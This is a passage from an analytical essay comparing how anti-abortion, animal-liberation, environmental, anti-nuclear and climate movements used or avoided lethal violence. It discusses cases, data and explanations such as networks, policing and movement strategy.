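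The *First Things* symposium gave several grounds for condemning Hill besides those about authority, intention and replaceable doctors. Ann Scheidler of the Pro-Life Action League argued that nobody can be sure what a doctor will do on a given day. She knew of doctors who had gone into their clinics one morning, cleared out their desks and quit. Francis Canavan, a Jesuit political scientist, wrote that the cause depended on persuading the public and that killings horrified the public, though he also wrote that the dead doctors deserved "no special sympathy". Alvare and colleagues record that the columnist Nat Hentoff thought the killings had weakened the movement so much that they had increased the number of abortions.

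Some in the movement did not want to rely on practical objections like Hentoff's. After Tiller's murder in 2009, one advocate told Christianity Today that the killing was "wrong because it's wrong," not because it hurt the movement.

The violence continued despite condemnation. Salvi attacked the Brookline clinics five months after the press conference in Washington. Militants then held a vigil outside his jail with signs that read "We Love You, John", according to Sojourners. Most of the movement condemned him, but the editor of one diocesan newspaper blamed the killings on the Supreme Court.

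### A common belief and a handful of killers

Richard Land, the Southern Baptist official who opposed Hill, wrote that millions of Americans regarded abortion as the taking of innocent life, and that all but an "infinitesimal number" of them also thought it wrong to murder doctors. Tens of millions of Americans probably share the belief about abortion. Seven people account for the eleven deaths, counting Dear, who never stood trial. If only 20 million Americans held the belief, that would be about one killer for every three million believers over almost half a century.

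Shallow belief could explain much of why so few people who call abortion murder have killed to stop it, since many of them never do anything about it. But committed activists rarely killed either. Police made almost 34,000 arrests at clinic blockades, so even if they had arrested each blockader ten times, more than 3,000 people were willing to go to jail for the cause, and nearly all of them went no further than sitting in front of a door.

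The belief also does not explain when and where the killings happened. Abortion opponents had been calling abortion murder since long before 1993, yet five of the eleven deaths occurred in a 22-month period that began that year. The first three murders took place in one small city. Catholics around the world hear the same teaching about unborn life, but most of the recorded incidents occurred in the United States, with others in Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

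The claim of moral equivalence does explain the choice of victims. It is hard to see why anyone would shoot a gynaecologist or a receptionist without thinking of a clinic as a place of killing. Independent Catholic News' *Florida* reports that Hill maintained until his execution that he had prevented abortions. So the claim may well be nearly necessary for these attacks, and it may have raised the risk of violence among people who heard it. But something else must distinguish the seven attackers from the millions who did not turn to violence.

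### How people joined

People may join the anti-abortion movement before they form strong beliefs about abortion. For *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008), the sociologist Ziad Munson collected the life histories of 82 activists in four parts of the United States and interviewed people with similar backgrounds who had never become active. Only 13% of the activists had contacted an organisation on their own because of strong convictions, according to Christianity Today's review, *The Accidental Activists* (2010). About half had been undecided about abortion, or in favour of keeping it legal, before they joined. In Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization*, Munson says that almost one in four had once held pro-choice views.

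Most of the activists went to their first meeting or protest with a friend, relative or colleague. One woman attended a hearing on abortion because her doctor urged her to. People were most open to such invitations at a turning point in their lives, such as a move, a divorce or the birth of a first child. They formed firm beliefs later, among other activists.

These are people's memories of what they used to think, and converts may exaggerate how much they have changed. Daniel Cere, who reviewed Munson in Commonweal, also thought he underrated the sense of conversion in those first meetings. But if Munson is even roughly right, a strong belief that abortion is murder often results from being in the movement, so it does little to explain what made an attacker different from the activists around him.

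Munson studied ordinary activists, so he cannot show that people learn to approve of killing in the same way, but his account of the movement's structure suggests how it might happen. He found four separate streams whose members seldom mixed: political campaigning, public education, help for pregnant women, and direct action such as blockades. The great majority helped pregnant women, mostly at crisis pregnancy centres, and organisations in that stream often barred their members from direct action. These bans kept the organisations out of trouble, but they also meant that blockaders spent less time with the movement's more moderate members.

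### What the attackers had in common

Several of the killers had ties to other militants. The Southern Poverty Law Center describes Griffin as an activist with the group Rescue America. According to the National Abortion Federation's *2021 Violence & Disruption Statistics*, his mentor was John Burt, a former Ku Klux Klan member. Police had arrested Kopp at blockades long before he shot Slepian. Roeder had visited Shannon in prison, where she was serving time for shooting the man he later murdered.

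Hill is a harder case. Christianity Today reports that he had not connected with any rescue group, and many abortion opponents described him as a disturbed loner. Yet *Florida v. Hill* describes him as a recent recruit to a radical faction that approved of killing, and The Village Voice calls C. Roy McMillan, another signer, his longtime friend. Both descriptions can be true. Hill had lost his church and had no organisation to restrain him, but 33 people had put their names to his argument, which fits the network explanation.

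Hill's case also shows why the causal order is hard to establish. The elders expelled him because he was already defending murder. Expulsion may have removed a restraint, or he may already have been beyond anyone's control. Susan Carpenter-McMillan, a California activist who had spoken to him four months before the shooting, said she had found him "a tragedy waiting to happen".

Dear fits the network explanation poorly, because no group is known to have recruited or encouraged him. Jonathon Booth, a law professor who commented on the case for CPR News, said that Dear had voiced delusions in court and was too delusional to help in his own defence. Dear used the movement's language to describe what he had done, but his illness makes it difficult to say how much that language influenced him.

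Some of the attackers began by attacking property. Shannon, who shot Tiller, admitted to a series of earlier arsons at clinics, and the Birmingham bomber had already set off bombs elsewhere. Bray and Brockhoeft attacked buildings and later defended murder, but did not kill anyone themselves.

Another possibility is that militants turned to killing when blockades stopped working. Arrests at blockades fell from 3,885 in 1991 to 1,236 in 1993 and 217 in 1994, and the killings began during that decline. Hill attacked two months after the FACE Act made it a federal crime to block a clinic, and a month after the Supreme Court upheld protest-free zones around clinics. The movement had also suffered larger defeats in 1992, when the Court reaffirmed the right to abortion and voters elected a president who supported it.

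The timing does not establish whether defeat led activists to violence. Activists blockaded clinics 66 times in 1993, more often than in 1990 or 1991, so blockades were still common when Griffin killed Gunn. Blockades continued to decline through the rest of the decade, but killings became rarer too. If defeat led to violence, a victory should have reduced it, but when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, arsons rose from two to four and threats from 182 to 218, though nobody died. The National Abortion Federation's *2022 Violence & Disruption Statistics* (2023) attributes the rise to extremists who felt emboldened and travelled to states where abortion was still legal.

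This evidence comes from only seven killers. Much of what is known about their friends comes from journalists and the movement's opponents, who looked into those friendships because the men had killed. Nobody has collected the same information about a sample of blockaders who never hurt anyone. Many of them must also have known Bray or Burt, quarrelled with their pastors and watched the blockades fail.

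Blockades have begun to return. In 2025, President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the FACE Act, and Randall Terry helped found a new group, Rescue Resurrection, which blockaded a clinic in Memphis that December. The federation counted six blockades that year, up from one in 2024. If militants kill because they can no longer blockade, the return of blockades should make killings less likely. Threats doubled in the same year, which suggests the opposite, but one year of small numbers is weak evidence.

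## Radical environmentalism and animal liberation

*An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks by Environmental and Animal Rights* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013) counted 239 bombings and arsons in the United States between 1995 and 2010 by the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front, an environmental group modelled on it. Neither group has killed anyone in more than three decades, according to HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* (2026). By comparison, the National Abortion Federation counted 245 anti-abortion bombings and arsons between 1977 and 2024, along with eleven murders.

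Radical environmentalists and animal liberationists both believed they were resisting destruction on a vast scale, and animal liberationists compared farms and laboratories to slavery and the Holocaust. If claiming that a practice is morally equivalent to an atrocity leads people to kill, these movements should have produced killers too.

### Earth First! and the Earth Liberation Front

Dave Foreman and other disillusioned conservationists founded Earth First! in 1980, under the slogan "No compromise in defense of Mother Earth". Many radical environmentalists accepted deep ecology, the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess's view that everything in nature has equal value, and came to expect an environmental collapse. Their inspiration was *The Monkey Wrench Gang*, Edward Abbey's 1975 novel about four saboteurs in the American Southwest. *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal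 Rights Groups* (Carson, 2010) recounts that Foreman later published a sabotage manual with a foreword by Abbey.

Sabotage could still hurt people. Some activists put metal spikes into trees to stop companies from logging them. In May 1987, a saw at a California mill hit a spike that somebody had left in a log, severely injuring George Alexander, a mill worker. Judi Bari, an Earth First! leader, later led a public renunciation of tree spiking.

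Radicals from Earth First! formed the Earth Liberation Front in Britain in the 1990s to concentrate on sabotage, and Americans soon took up the name. In 1998 they burned buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, causing $12 million in damage. On New Year's Eve 1999 they set fire to offices at Michigan State University that housed a programme on genetically engineered crops, causing about $1 million in damage. They feared what the programme's crops would do later, whereas a logging company would already have cut down trees they wanted to protect. The most costly attack in Carson's records, on a condominium complex in San Diego, caused an estimated $50 million in damage.

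In Chermak and colleagues' data on both groups, private homes were the most common target (23% of attacks), ahead of food plants and car dealerships. Many of these homes were probably new, since opposition to urban sprawl motivated 23% of the attacks. But setting fire to an occupied home was violence as well as an attack on property.

### Rules in place of leaders

Both groups practised leaderless resistance. Activists worked in small cells that mostly did not know each other, so an arrested member could betray only a few people. As with the Army of God, anyone could join by attacking in the group's name. But this structure left nobody with the authority to forbid an attack, and neither group had a membership list from which to expel anyone.

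Published guidelines set some of the limits that a leader might otherwise have set. The Animal Liberation Front's guidelines required activists to take "all necessary precautions against harming any animal, human or nonhuman" (quoted in Ellefsen and Busher, 2020, *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign*), and the Earth Liberation Front adopted almost the same rule. Any group of vegetarians or vegans that followed the Animal Liberation Front's guidelines could call itself part of the organization. People could therefore learn what the movement would approve of without meeting anyone in it, and activists who ignored the rule had no right to use the name.

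The British group's supporters also raised money for activists facing trial, which gave the supporters some power to enforce the rule. In 1995 attackers firebombed a pub because two exporters of live animals drank there. The landlord's family was home upstairs and may have been asleep. The supporters voted narrowly not to fund the defendants, though they still offered moral support. *The internal brakes on violent escalation* treats the refusal as a sanction that may have deterred others, and records no similar attack in Britain afterwards.

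But activists could get around the guidelines by acting under another name. In 1981 Ronnie Lee, who had helped found the Animal Liberation Front, advised it to keep its policy against violence for tactical reasons, but added that nothing stopped people from setting up new groups, under other names, that allowed violence against "animal abusers". An attack meant to injure someone would break the Front's rules and probably carry another group's name. The absence of deaths in the Front's record is therefore partly a matter of definition, and a fair count has to include every group.

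Carson cites the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman's warning that, without a hierarchy, nobody can moderate the most extreme cells. That assumes leaders would be more moderate than their followers, and in Britain they often were not. The journalist David Henshaw wrote that a harder-line leadership had taken over the Animal Liberation Front by 1981, with Lee's approval. An academic interviewed for the British case study said much the same about the later campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences. A written rule may have restrained activists more than those leaders would have.

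### Attacks on people in Britain

The British case study appears in *The internal brakes on violent escalation*. According to CREST, the research centre that published it, Busher, Holbrook and Macklin used activists' memoirs, movement publications, press reports, television documentaries, earlier research, and interviews with two former activists and one academic expert. Memoirs tend to flatter their authors' movements, and three interviews can do little to correct that.

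The movement grew out of hunt sabotage, in which protesters disrupt fox hunts. In 1972 Lee, Cliff Goodman and four others founded the Band of Mercy. They were frustrated that progress was slow and that hunt supporters could easily attack saboteurs who had promised not to fight back. The group damaged hunt vehicles and, in 1973, set fire to an animal laboratory under construction. Lee and Goodman went to prison after a raid on a supplier of laboratory animals. On their release in 1976, Goodman gave up activism, while Lee and 30 others founded the Animal Liberation Front, which did about £250,000 of damage in its first year.

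Activists began to target individuals in 1980, when they painted messages at the home of a pharmaceutical company employee. Two years later, attackers calling themselves the Animal Rights Militia sent letter bombs to the leaders of Britain's main political parties. Others using the same name attacked scientists' homes and cars in the winter of 1985–86, then announced that they would give no more warnings. In June 1990, unknown attackers bombed the cars of a vet at a defence laboratory and a scientist at Bristol University. Shrapnel from the second bomb reportedly injured a baby in a passing pushchair.

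A third name, the Justice Department, appeared in 1993. People using it claimed 31 attacks that year and about 100 in 1994. Unlike most of the movement, they said openly that they wanted to injure their targets. One letter bomb exploded in the hands of a secretary at a shipping company, causing minor injuries.

These names did not necessarily belong to separate organisations, and Henshaw thought they were little more than acronyms invented for the occasion. The case study links the Militia's 1994 fires to Barry Horne and the shipping company bomb to Gurjeet Aujla, and says that both men worked largely alone. This fits the network explanation, since neither had many comrades who might have objected. But both men may have worked alone as a precaution, as people who plan bombings have good reason to do.

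### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

In 1999 three experienced activists launched Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty to close Huntingdon, then the world's largest contractor for animal experiments. The public organisation researched the company and its business partners, published the names of targets and held demonstrations. Underground activists, many of whom identified with the Animal Liberation Front, used the same information to carry out attacks. More than 250 companies cut ties with Huntingdon during the campaign. In 2001 the firm was reportedly hours from bankruptcy when the Bank of England intervened.

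In February 2001 someone hit the company's chief executive, Brian Cass, over the head with a pick-axe handle outside his home. Its marketing director, Andrew Gay, was assaulted on his doorstep. The campaign's spokeswoman condemned the attacks, but some prominent activists, including Lee, either failed to condemn them or seemed to approve.

Beatings remained rare, but intimidation was common. The pharmaceutical industry's trade association recorded 135 visits in 2001 to the homes of people linked to Huntingdon. Activists burned cars in driveways, threatened to harm people's children and sent letters to neighbours accusing them of being paedophiles. These threats made the campaign violent, even though it killed nobody.

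Ellefsen and Busher interviewed twenty activists, most of whom had been in prison, as well as two police representatives, a Huntingdon director and others. They conclude that the campaign's strategy limited its violence. The campaign aimed to make Huntingdon unprofitable, and threats and property attacks had already driven the company's partners away. Serious injuries would have added little and would have damaged the public campaign, which the underground activists relied on for targets and direction. This part of their account is partly inference, because the interviewers had not asked about restraint. Most of the activists interviewed also came from the public side of the campaign.

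By the same reasoning, it was unusually easy for the campaign to stop short of killing because it had a target it could hurt financially and, for a while, it was winning. Movements that lack such a target cannot count on the same restraint.

### What the American data show

For the United States, Carson, LaFree and Dugan (2012), in *Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, analysed 1,069 criminal incidents from 1970 to 2007. They found that the attackers overwhelmingly aimed to damage property. Good Authority's *Ecoterrorism* (2014) gives the breakdown:

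| Type of attack | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a facility | 933 | 87.3% |
| Bombing or explosion | 55 | 5.1% |
| Armed assault | 44 | 4.1% |
| Unarmed assault | 30 | 2.8% |
| Assassination | 3 | 0.3% |
| Unknown | 4 | 0.4% |

The assassination category includes failed attempts, so the three assassinations need not be three deaths. In an earlier version of the data, with 1,056 incidents, Carson found one death and ten injuries. The dead man was Hyram Kitchen, dean of the University of Tennessee's veterinary school, who was shot in his driveway on 8 February 1990. A month earlier, animal rights groups had reportedly threatened to kill one veterinary dean a month for a year. Prosecutors never charged anyone, so his death may not belong in the count. The count evidently leaves out the three people killed in those years by Theodore Kaczynski, the anti-technology bomber.

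About 19% of the incidents in Carson's version targeted people, more than twice the share of assaults and assassinations in the table. The additional incidents presumably include threats, so "almost always against property" is accurate for physical attacks but less so when threats are counted.

The records have other weaknesses. Carson could find independent confirmation for only about 30% of her cases. Her largest source was the Foundation for Biomedical Research, which lobbied for tougher laws against these activists. Activists also sometimes claimed damage they had not done. Carson probably missed a lot of minor vandalism, which rarely makes the news, so a complete list would probably show an even larger share of property attacks. As with the figures on abortion clinics, the count of deaths is the most reliable.

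The number of "terrorist" incidents is far less reliable. In 2010, Carson classed 59% of the incidents as terrorism, counting extensive or irreversible damage and even the release of animals. Two years later, she and her co-authors classed 17% as terrorism, using almost the same incidents and a definition from the same database.

Data from other countries show a similar pattern. Sivan Hirsch-Hoefler and Cas Mudde, who wrote the Good Authority article, counted 5,578 criminal acts by animal rights activists worldwide between 2003 and 2010. Two-thirds were vandalism, 14.5% were visits to people's homes, and none was an assassination. Their source was an activist magazine that relied mostly on activists' own reports. The activists had reason to leave out anything embarrassing, but they could hardly have hidden a murder.

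### Why so few killings

A few animal liberationists concluded, as Paul Hill had, that killing could be justified to save lives. Jerry Vlasak, an American press officer for the Animal Liberation Front, argued that killing five, ten or fifteen people who experimented on animals could save millions of animals. No lethal attack followed. Claims of moral equivalence are therefore not enough to lead people to kill, even when someone says openly that those claims might justify killing.

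Most activists used the comparisons to defend rescue and sabotage rather than killing. They cited the Underground Railroad, which helped people escape from slavery, or asked whether anyone would object to destroying a Nazi gas chamber. Animal liberationists could do both. They could carry a rabbit out of a laboratory, for example, whereas opponents of abortion have no way to carry a fetus out of a clinic. This suggests that divisible harm may give people a reason to act but not to kill, provided they can prevent some of it without killing.

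The activists' creed probably helped too. The pacifist newspaper *Peace News*, which stopped handling the Animal Liberation Front supporters' mail in 1984, objected that "even vivisectors are animals". But a belief in the value of all life cannot be the whole explanation, because opponents of abortion profess one as well. Hill made an exception to it by treating the doctor as an aggressor. The animal activists' guidelines protected all humans, even the guilty, which made that argument harder to use. However, Lee once said that the Animal Liberation Front had refrained from killing its enemies for tactical reasons rather than on principle.

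Those tactics depended largely on sympathizers. The Huntingdon campaign reportedly raised more than £1 million from street stalls and collections, money that a murder would have put at risk. Activists also saw the public reaction in 2004, when members of a separate campaign stole the body of Gladys Hammond from her grave. Her son-in-law was a partner in a farm that bred guinea pigs for experiments. The farm gave in, but the theft caused widespread disgust, and nobody repeated the tactic. One former prisoner told Ellefsen and Busher that it had been "a master stroke" in the short term and a public relations disaster in the long term.

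American evidence for this explanation is weaker. The 25 activists Carson interviewed said that crime discredited their movement. But they were mostly law-abiding, and she met about half of them at a terrorism research centre, where they may have been guarded. She also found no significant change in the frequency of attacks after Alexander's injury and Kitchen's murder, when sympathizers had most reason to object. This does not rule out an effect on violence against people, since most of the attacks she counted were against property, and sympathizers may have continued to tolerate those.

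Policing made activism riskier and eventually helped to end the Huntingdon campaign, but it does not explain why the violence had limits at the campaign's height. Former activists said that restrictions on lawful protest had pushed some people towards more serious attacks. Splinter groups from failing movements sometimes turn to killing, but the British activists who remained after the campaign collapsed did not. Many tried instead to persuade the public, partly because they feared prison and partly because they had decided that they needed public support.

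Isolation from lawful activists also did not lead to killing in the United States. Chermak and colleagues found that very few of the convicted arsonists and bombers had taken part in lawful campaigning before their crimes, and that most had worked in small cells. The network explanation predicts that such people are dangerous, and they were, but they attacked buildings rather than people. The explanation needs to account for what cell members believe, since a small group can enforce a rule against killing as well as encourage its members to break it.

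The same study counts people as extremists partly because they believe that the earth or its animals are in imminent danger, so it cannot show whether that belief made anyone more likely to attack. Its findings do show that people can expect a catastrophe soon, commit serious crimes to prevent it and still avoid killing.

Luck certainly saved lives in Britain, where the Justice Department's attackers used more than a hundred devices in two years, many of them sent by post, and could easily have killed a postal worker or a secretary. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the American record. Ten of the eleven people who died in attacks on abortion providers were shot, and gunmen who mean to kill seldom fail by accident. American animal liberationists and environmentalists could buy the same guns, but apart from the unsolved murder of Kitchen, there is no sign in Carson's data that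 any of them shot a person dead.

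## Nuclear and climate warnings: many protesters, few attackers

Opponents of nuclear power, nuclear weapons and fossil fuels have predicted disasters as large as any in politics. Millions of people have marched with them, but very few have attacked anyone. Opponents of nuclear power gave much the same warning everywhere, so the warning alone can't explain why the violence ranged from almost none in the United States to a rocket attack in France and five killings in the Basque Country.

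### Nuclear power in three countries

American opponents of nuclear power warned of meltdowns, cancers and waste that would stay dangerous for thousands of years. In 1974 Sam Lovejoy, a Massachusetts farmer, toppled a weather tower at the site of a planned plant and then turned himself in. Most later protesters damaged nothing. In May 1977 police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied the construction site at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The Clamshell Alliance had trained them in nonviolence beforehand. In 1981 police made about 1,900 arrests at a blockade of the Diablo Canyon plant in California.

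Seabrook and Diablo Canyon both opened despite years of protest. The protesters did not start attacking engineers, even though they had failed to stop the plants they feared most. Opponents did better elsewhere through licensing hearings, lawsuits and local votes, and in 1989 voters in Sacramento closed a working reactor.

French opponents had fewer ways to be heard. Superphénix, at Creys-Malville near Lyon, was a fast breeder reactor, which runs on plutonium and can make more of it. According to *Fast Breeder Reactors in France* (Schneider, 2009), the public inquiry lasted one month in 1974, and the government did not formally authorise the plant until May 1977, after construction of the reactor had begun. By then, about 50 municipalities had opposed it, some 1,300 scientists from the Geneva region had signed an open letter, and 20,000 people had occupied the site. A parliamentary committee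 later described the local consultation as "minimal".

On 31 July 1977 about 50,000 people marched towards the site, and the march turned violent. *Memento Malville*, an activist history by the Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre, puts the crowd at 60,000, facing 5,000 gendarmes and 2,500 blast grenades. One grenade killed Vital Michalon, a local teacher. Another man lost a hand, another lost a foot, and about a hundred people were injured. According to Pastural's television report *Twentieth anniversary of the death of Vital Michalon*, the authorities at first said that Michalon had had a heart attack. In an account preserved by the Institut Tribune Socialiste (1977), one marcher blamed the organisers' hesitation as well as the police, and wrote that it was now up to each person to face his own responsibilities.

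Some people might have taken Michalon's death as permission to act alone, but for most it seems to have been a reason to stay at home. The historian Andrew Tompkins interviewed almost 70 French and West German activists for *Better Active than Radioactive!* (2016). In a reply to a reviewer of the book, he says that mass demonstrations declined after protest violence escalated in 1976 and 1977, and that the movement nearly split as each faction tried its own tactics. The factions were able to march together again around 1980 because they refused to discuss violence at length. Tompkins has also written that the local movement at Malville never fully recovered.

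Panchasi (2018), reviewing *Better Active Than Radioactive!*, stresses that the movement alternated between mass protest, boycotts, hunger strikes, occupations and sabotage. It did not drift steadily towards violence. Saboteurs bombed the unfinished plant at Fessenheim, in Alsace, in 1975, two years before Michalon died, so his death can't explain why French sabotage began.

### The rockets at Superphénix

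Late on 18 January 1982, an attacker fired five rockets at the Superphénix reactor, which was still under construction and held no fuel. Nobody was hurt. According to Multinational Monitor's *French Nuclear Reactor Hit by Protest Missiles* (1982), an anonymous caller said that a "pacifist-ecologist" had taken precautions to avoid injuring staff. The aim was to slow construction and reopen the nuclear debate. The attack targeted property, but a stray rocket could easily have killed someone.

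The main local opposition group said it did not advocate this form of protest, and blamed the attackers' "despair" on the new Socialist government, which had broken a promise to halt the fast breeder programme. The timing fits, since the Socialists had come to power only eight months earlier. But the same government had also just given French opponents of nuclear power a large victory by cancelling another plant, at Plogoff in Brittany, after three years of local resistance.

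Chaïm Nissim, a Swiss engineer who also spent ten years as a Green member of Geneva's parliament, later described the attack in a memoir. In a text published with Jansen's biography, *Chaïm Nissim, un écologiste insoumis* (2018), he gave an explanation that had little to do with French energy policy: "I must save the world. I have always known it." He thought he might have got the idea from his mother, who used to say he would be the messiah. Jansen writes that Nissim's secret activities were a drug to him and that his family life kept him steady.

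Nissim wrote this decades later, and he may have remembered a political decision as a personal destiny. The simplest version of the network explanation fits him badly, because he had a wife, friends and many peaceful comrades. But he was unwilling to let them decide for him. He told Jansen that he hated team spirit, and that even in parliament he resented having to vote with his own party. Ties to moderate people may restrain only those who think they owe something to a group.

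The rockets reportedly came from the Red Army Faction, a West German militant group, through the international militant known as Carlos. Few protesters could have obtained such weapons without help from people already fighting a state. In 1994 the Swiss authorities arrested four activists, at first over the rocket attack and later on suspicion of contacts with Carlos, according to WISE's *Arrests anti nuclear activists Switzerland* (1994).

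Superphénix started up in 1985 despite the rocket attack, but leaks and other faults repeatedly forced its owners to shut it down. Swiss and French opponents went to court, and France's highest administrative court cancelled the reactor's restart licence in 1991 and its new operating permit in 1997. That June the Greens, whose programme put closing Superphénix first, joined the government, and the prime minister announced that the state would abandon the reactor. Schneider adds that some senior managers at the state electricity company had long thought it a costly mistake. The opponents won by lawful means twenty years after Michalon's death, and the reactor's faults helped them.

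### ETA and Lemóniz

At Lemóniz, on the Basque coast of Spain, a large peaceful movement opposed two reactors, and so did ETA, an armed separatist organisation. ETA first attacked a police post at the site in December 1977. Its bombs killed two workers there in March 1978 and a third in June 1979. In January 1981 it kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, and killed him about a week later. In May 1982 it murdered Ángel Pascual, who had taken over Ryan's work.

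ETA had already been attacking the plant for eighteen months when a Civil Guard's bullet killed Gladys del Estal, an anti-nuclear protester, on 3 June 1979, so police violence did not start the attacks. The next bomb came ten days after her death. Anger may have played some part in it, but ETA had already attacked the plant without that reason.

ETA also had a cause, weapons and a chain of command before it took an interest in reactors. It killed more than 800 people over its history, only five of them in its campaign against Lemóniz. The power station was a useful target for separatists because Madrid wanted it and many Basques did not, and the anti-nuclear warning brought ETA sympathy. ETA's campaign was therefore very different from a case in which a movement's own members come to believe that they must kill.

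Public disgust had little effect on ETA because the group got its recruits and money from the separatist cause and depended little on opponents of nuclear power. When ETA seized Ryan, a large crowd in Bilbao demanded his release, and his killing led to the first strike in protest against ETA. ETA still killed Pascual fifteen months later. British animal rights activists, by contrast, held back partly because they would have lost their supporters if they had murdered someone.

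Lemóniz never opened, and ETA's killings were one reason, which challenges the claim that violence always fails. But public doubts about safety and disagreements between the Spanish and Basque governments also delayed the work, and the Socialist government elected in 1982 then froze new nuclear plants all over Spain. The reactors might well have gone unused even if ETA had never attacked the project, but nobody can be sure.

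Of the three differences between these countries, the presence of an armed group best explains the killings, but it isn't enough by itself. West Germany had the Red Army Faction, and Tompkins says the escalation at demonstrations there had nothing to do with terrorism. Harsh policing may have helped produce the attack on Superphénix, but the attack came more than four years after Michalon's death. The chance to win by vote or in court probably kept many Americans in lawful politics, though it can't explain why those who lost also stayed peaceful.

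### Nuclear weapons: the Freeze and Plowshares

In the early 1980s, millions of Americans feared nuclear war, a harm that cannot be divided into smaller ones. Jonathan Schell's bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) argued that nuclear war could cause human extinction. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign asked only that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons.

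About a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, many of them in support of the Freeze. That November, voters approved it in eight of the nine states that held a referendum, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983. President Reagan rejected the idea, and the two governments never adopted it in that form. But supporters could always see something to do next, such as a petition, a town meeting or a vote in Congress. The movement's warning was also conditional on the arms race continuing, and the movement proposed a first step towards ending it.

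Some opponents of nuclear weapons used language as strong as any in the anti-abortion movement. In 1981 Raymond Hunthausen, the Catholic archbishop of Seattle, called the nuclear-armed Trident submarines based nearby "the Auschwitz of Puget Sound". A listener who took the comparison literally could have concluded that it was right to kill the crews, but Hunthausen then set a nonviolent example by withholding half of his income tax.

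Activists in the Plowshares movement went further than Hunthausen. In September 1980 eight people, including the priests Daniel and Philip Berrigan, entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania, hammered on the nose cones of nuclear warheads, poured blood on documents and waited for the police. The movement takes its name from the biblical promise that people will beat their swords into plowshares. Small groups, most of them Catholic, have carried out roughly a hundred similar actions since. Some participants have gone to prison for years, and in 1985 a judge gave two people 18-year sentences for damaging a missile silo in Missouri.

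These were property attacks, like the Animal Liberation Front's, but the activists carried them out openly. An arsonist who hopes to escape may be tempted to go further next time, and nobody outside his cell can argue with him. Plowshares activists acted under their own names and had to defend their actions in court and to their religious communities. They also had little practical reason to do more damage, because the United States had thousands of warheads and could repair or replace the ones they hit. The hammering made sense as an act of witness, and injuring a guard would have ruined it. But a movement that asks its members to wait for arrest will mostly attract people who already believe in nonviolence, so it is hard to say how much the practice itself restrained them.

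### Norman Mayer at the Washington Monument

Norman Mayer, a 66-year-old drifter and former hotel worker, is the American exception. On 8 December 1982, he parked a van at the Washington Monument and threatened to blow up the monument unless the government agreed to eliminate nuclear weapons. Eight tourists were inside the monument, and he let them go after a reporter began negotiating with him. Ten hours into the negotiation, he started to drive away, and police opened fire and killed him. Police said they had been aiming at the engine. They found no explosives in the van.

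Mayer's threat counts as violence because nobody could have known it was empty. It came five weeks after the Freeze had won its referendums, when the peace movement was stronger than it had been for twenty years. He had recently spent months outside the White House with large signs and found it useless. That failure may have hardened him, but it didn't give him the idea, because he had already tried to buy explosives in May, before he moved to Washington and took up the signs.

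Mayer knew other protesters from the peace vigil outside the White House. One of them, who believed in nonviolence, refused to join a plan against public monuments because Mayer could not guarantee that nobody would get hurt. That refusal removed a potential accomplice but left Mayer free to go on alone. The Freeze's leaders had even less influence over him, because he was not one of their organisers and had no position to lose.

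After Mayer's death, some peace activists mourned him without adopting his methods. William Thomas, who had started the vigil, wrote a memorial to him within two weeks. The writer Harlan Ellison sympathised with Mayer's aims and blamed the authorities for killing a man whose threat he thought was obviously a bluff. The mourners did not hold up that threat as a model, and Mayer had killed nobody. Otherwise, their sympathy might have encouraged imitators, as praise from the Army of God may have done among abortion opponents.

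### Climate: deadlines, mass death and sitting in the road

The climate movement is a harder test of certainty framing because its leaders attached dates to the disaster. About a thousand people launched Extinction Rebellion in London in October 2018, and the group demanded that Britain reach net zero emissions by 2025. Co-founder Roger Hallam predicted that six billion people would die this century. Just Stop Oil followed in Britain in 2022, and the German group Last Generation named itself for the belief that its members belonged to the last generation able to prevent climate collapse. All three groups blocked roads, accepted arrest and publicly committed to nonviolence.

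Some members also made claims of moral equivalence. For *Repression as the Closing of the Public Space and Sphere*, Thabourey (2026) interviewed thirty Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil activists in 2023. Many had come to describe themselves as resisting a "fascist" government that was committing "genocide". One, who had been arrested more than twenty times, spoke of pushing against "this genocidal government" for a grandson's sake. This activist responded by blocking roads, taking the punishment and going back.

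Some climate activists have used sabotage or violence. *Why Climate Sabotage Remains an Unlikely Strategy* (Gordon, 2025) lists two women who burned construction machines on an American oil pipeline in 2016, and German activists who damaged equipment at a gas terminal in 2022. In France that year, members of Soulèvements de la Terre, a group that opposes road and reservoir projects, fired improvised firework mortars at police officers. At a German coal mine in 2019, police beat five protesters so badly that they needed hospital treatment, and four officers were hurt, reportedly when protesters resisted. Even with these cases included, Gordon finds a "near absence of violence", which he thinks could be considered surprising.

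Part of his explanation is that the targets are everywhere. Strikers at General Motors in 1936 could paralyse the company by occupying a few factories that made car bodies. Nearly all of modern life depends on fossil fuels, so saboteurs would need to work on a huge scale to raise the cost of burning them. If they succeeded, the public would pay more for energy and might turn against climate policy. Preventing some emissions does prevent some harm, but one saboteur would prevent so little that nobody could tell who had been saved.

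### Did arrests and long sentences push activists into sabotage?

Britain has punished climate protest unusually hard. Between 2019 and 2024, 17% of climate and environmental protests there led to arrests, compared with an international average of 6.3%, according to research quoted in Extinction Rebellion UK's *Repression Research*. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists, whom he called "fanatics", to four or five years in prison for planning to block a motorway. The Court of Appeal shortened the sentences in March 2025. Index on Censorship's *Just Stop Oil climate protests feel the chill* (2025) reports sentences of 18 to 30 months for activists who planned to glue themselves to a runway but never reached it. In The Ecologist's *Prison 'used more' for climate, genocide activists*, researchers count 286 cases of imprisoned climate and Palestine solidarity protesters.

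Heavy sentences like these for open protest could make sabotage more attractive by narrowing the difference in risk between the two. Someone who sits in a road is sure to be caught, while someone who damages a machine at night may get away with it.

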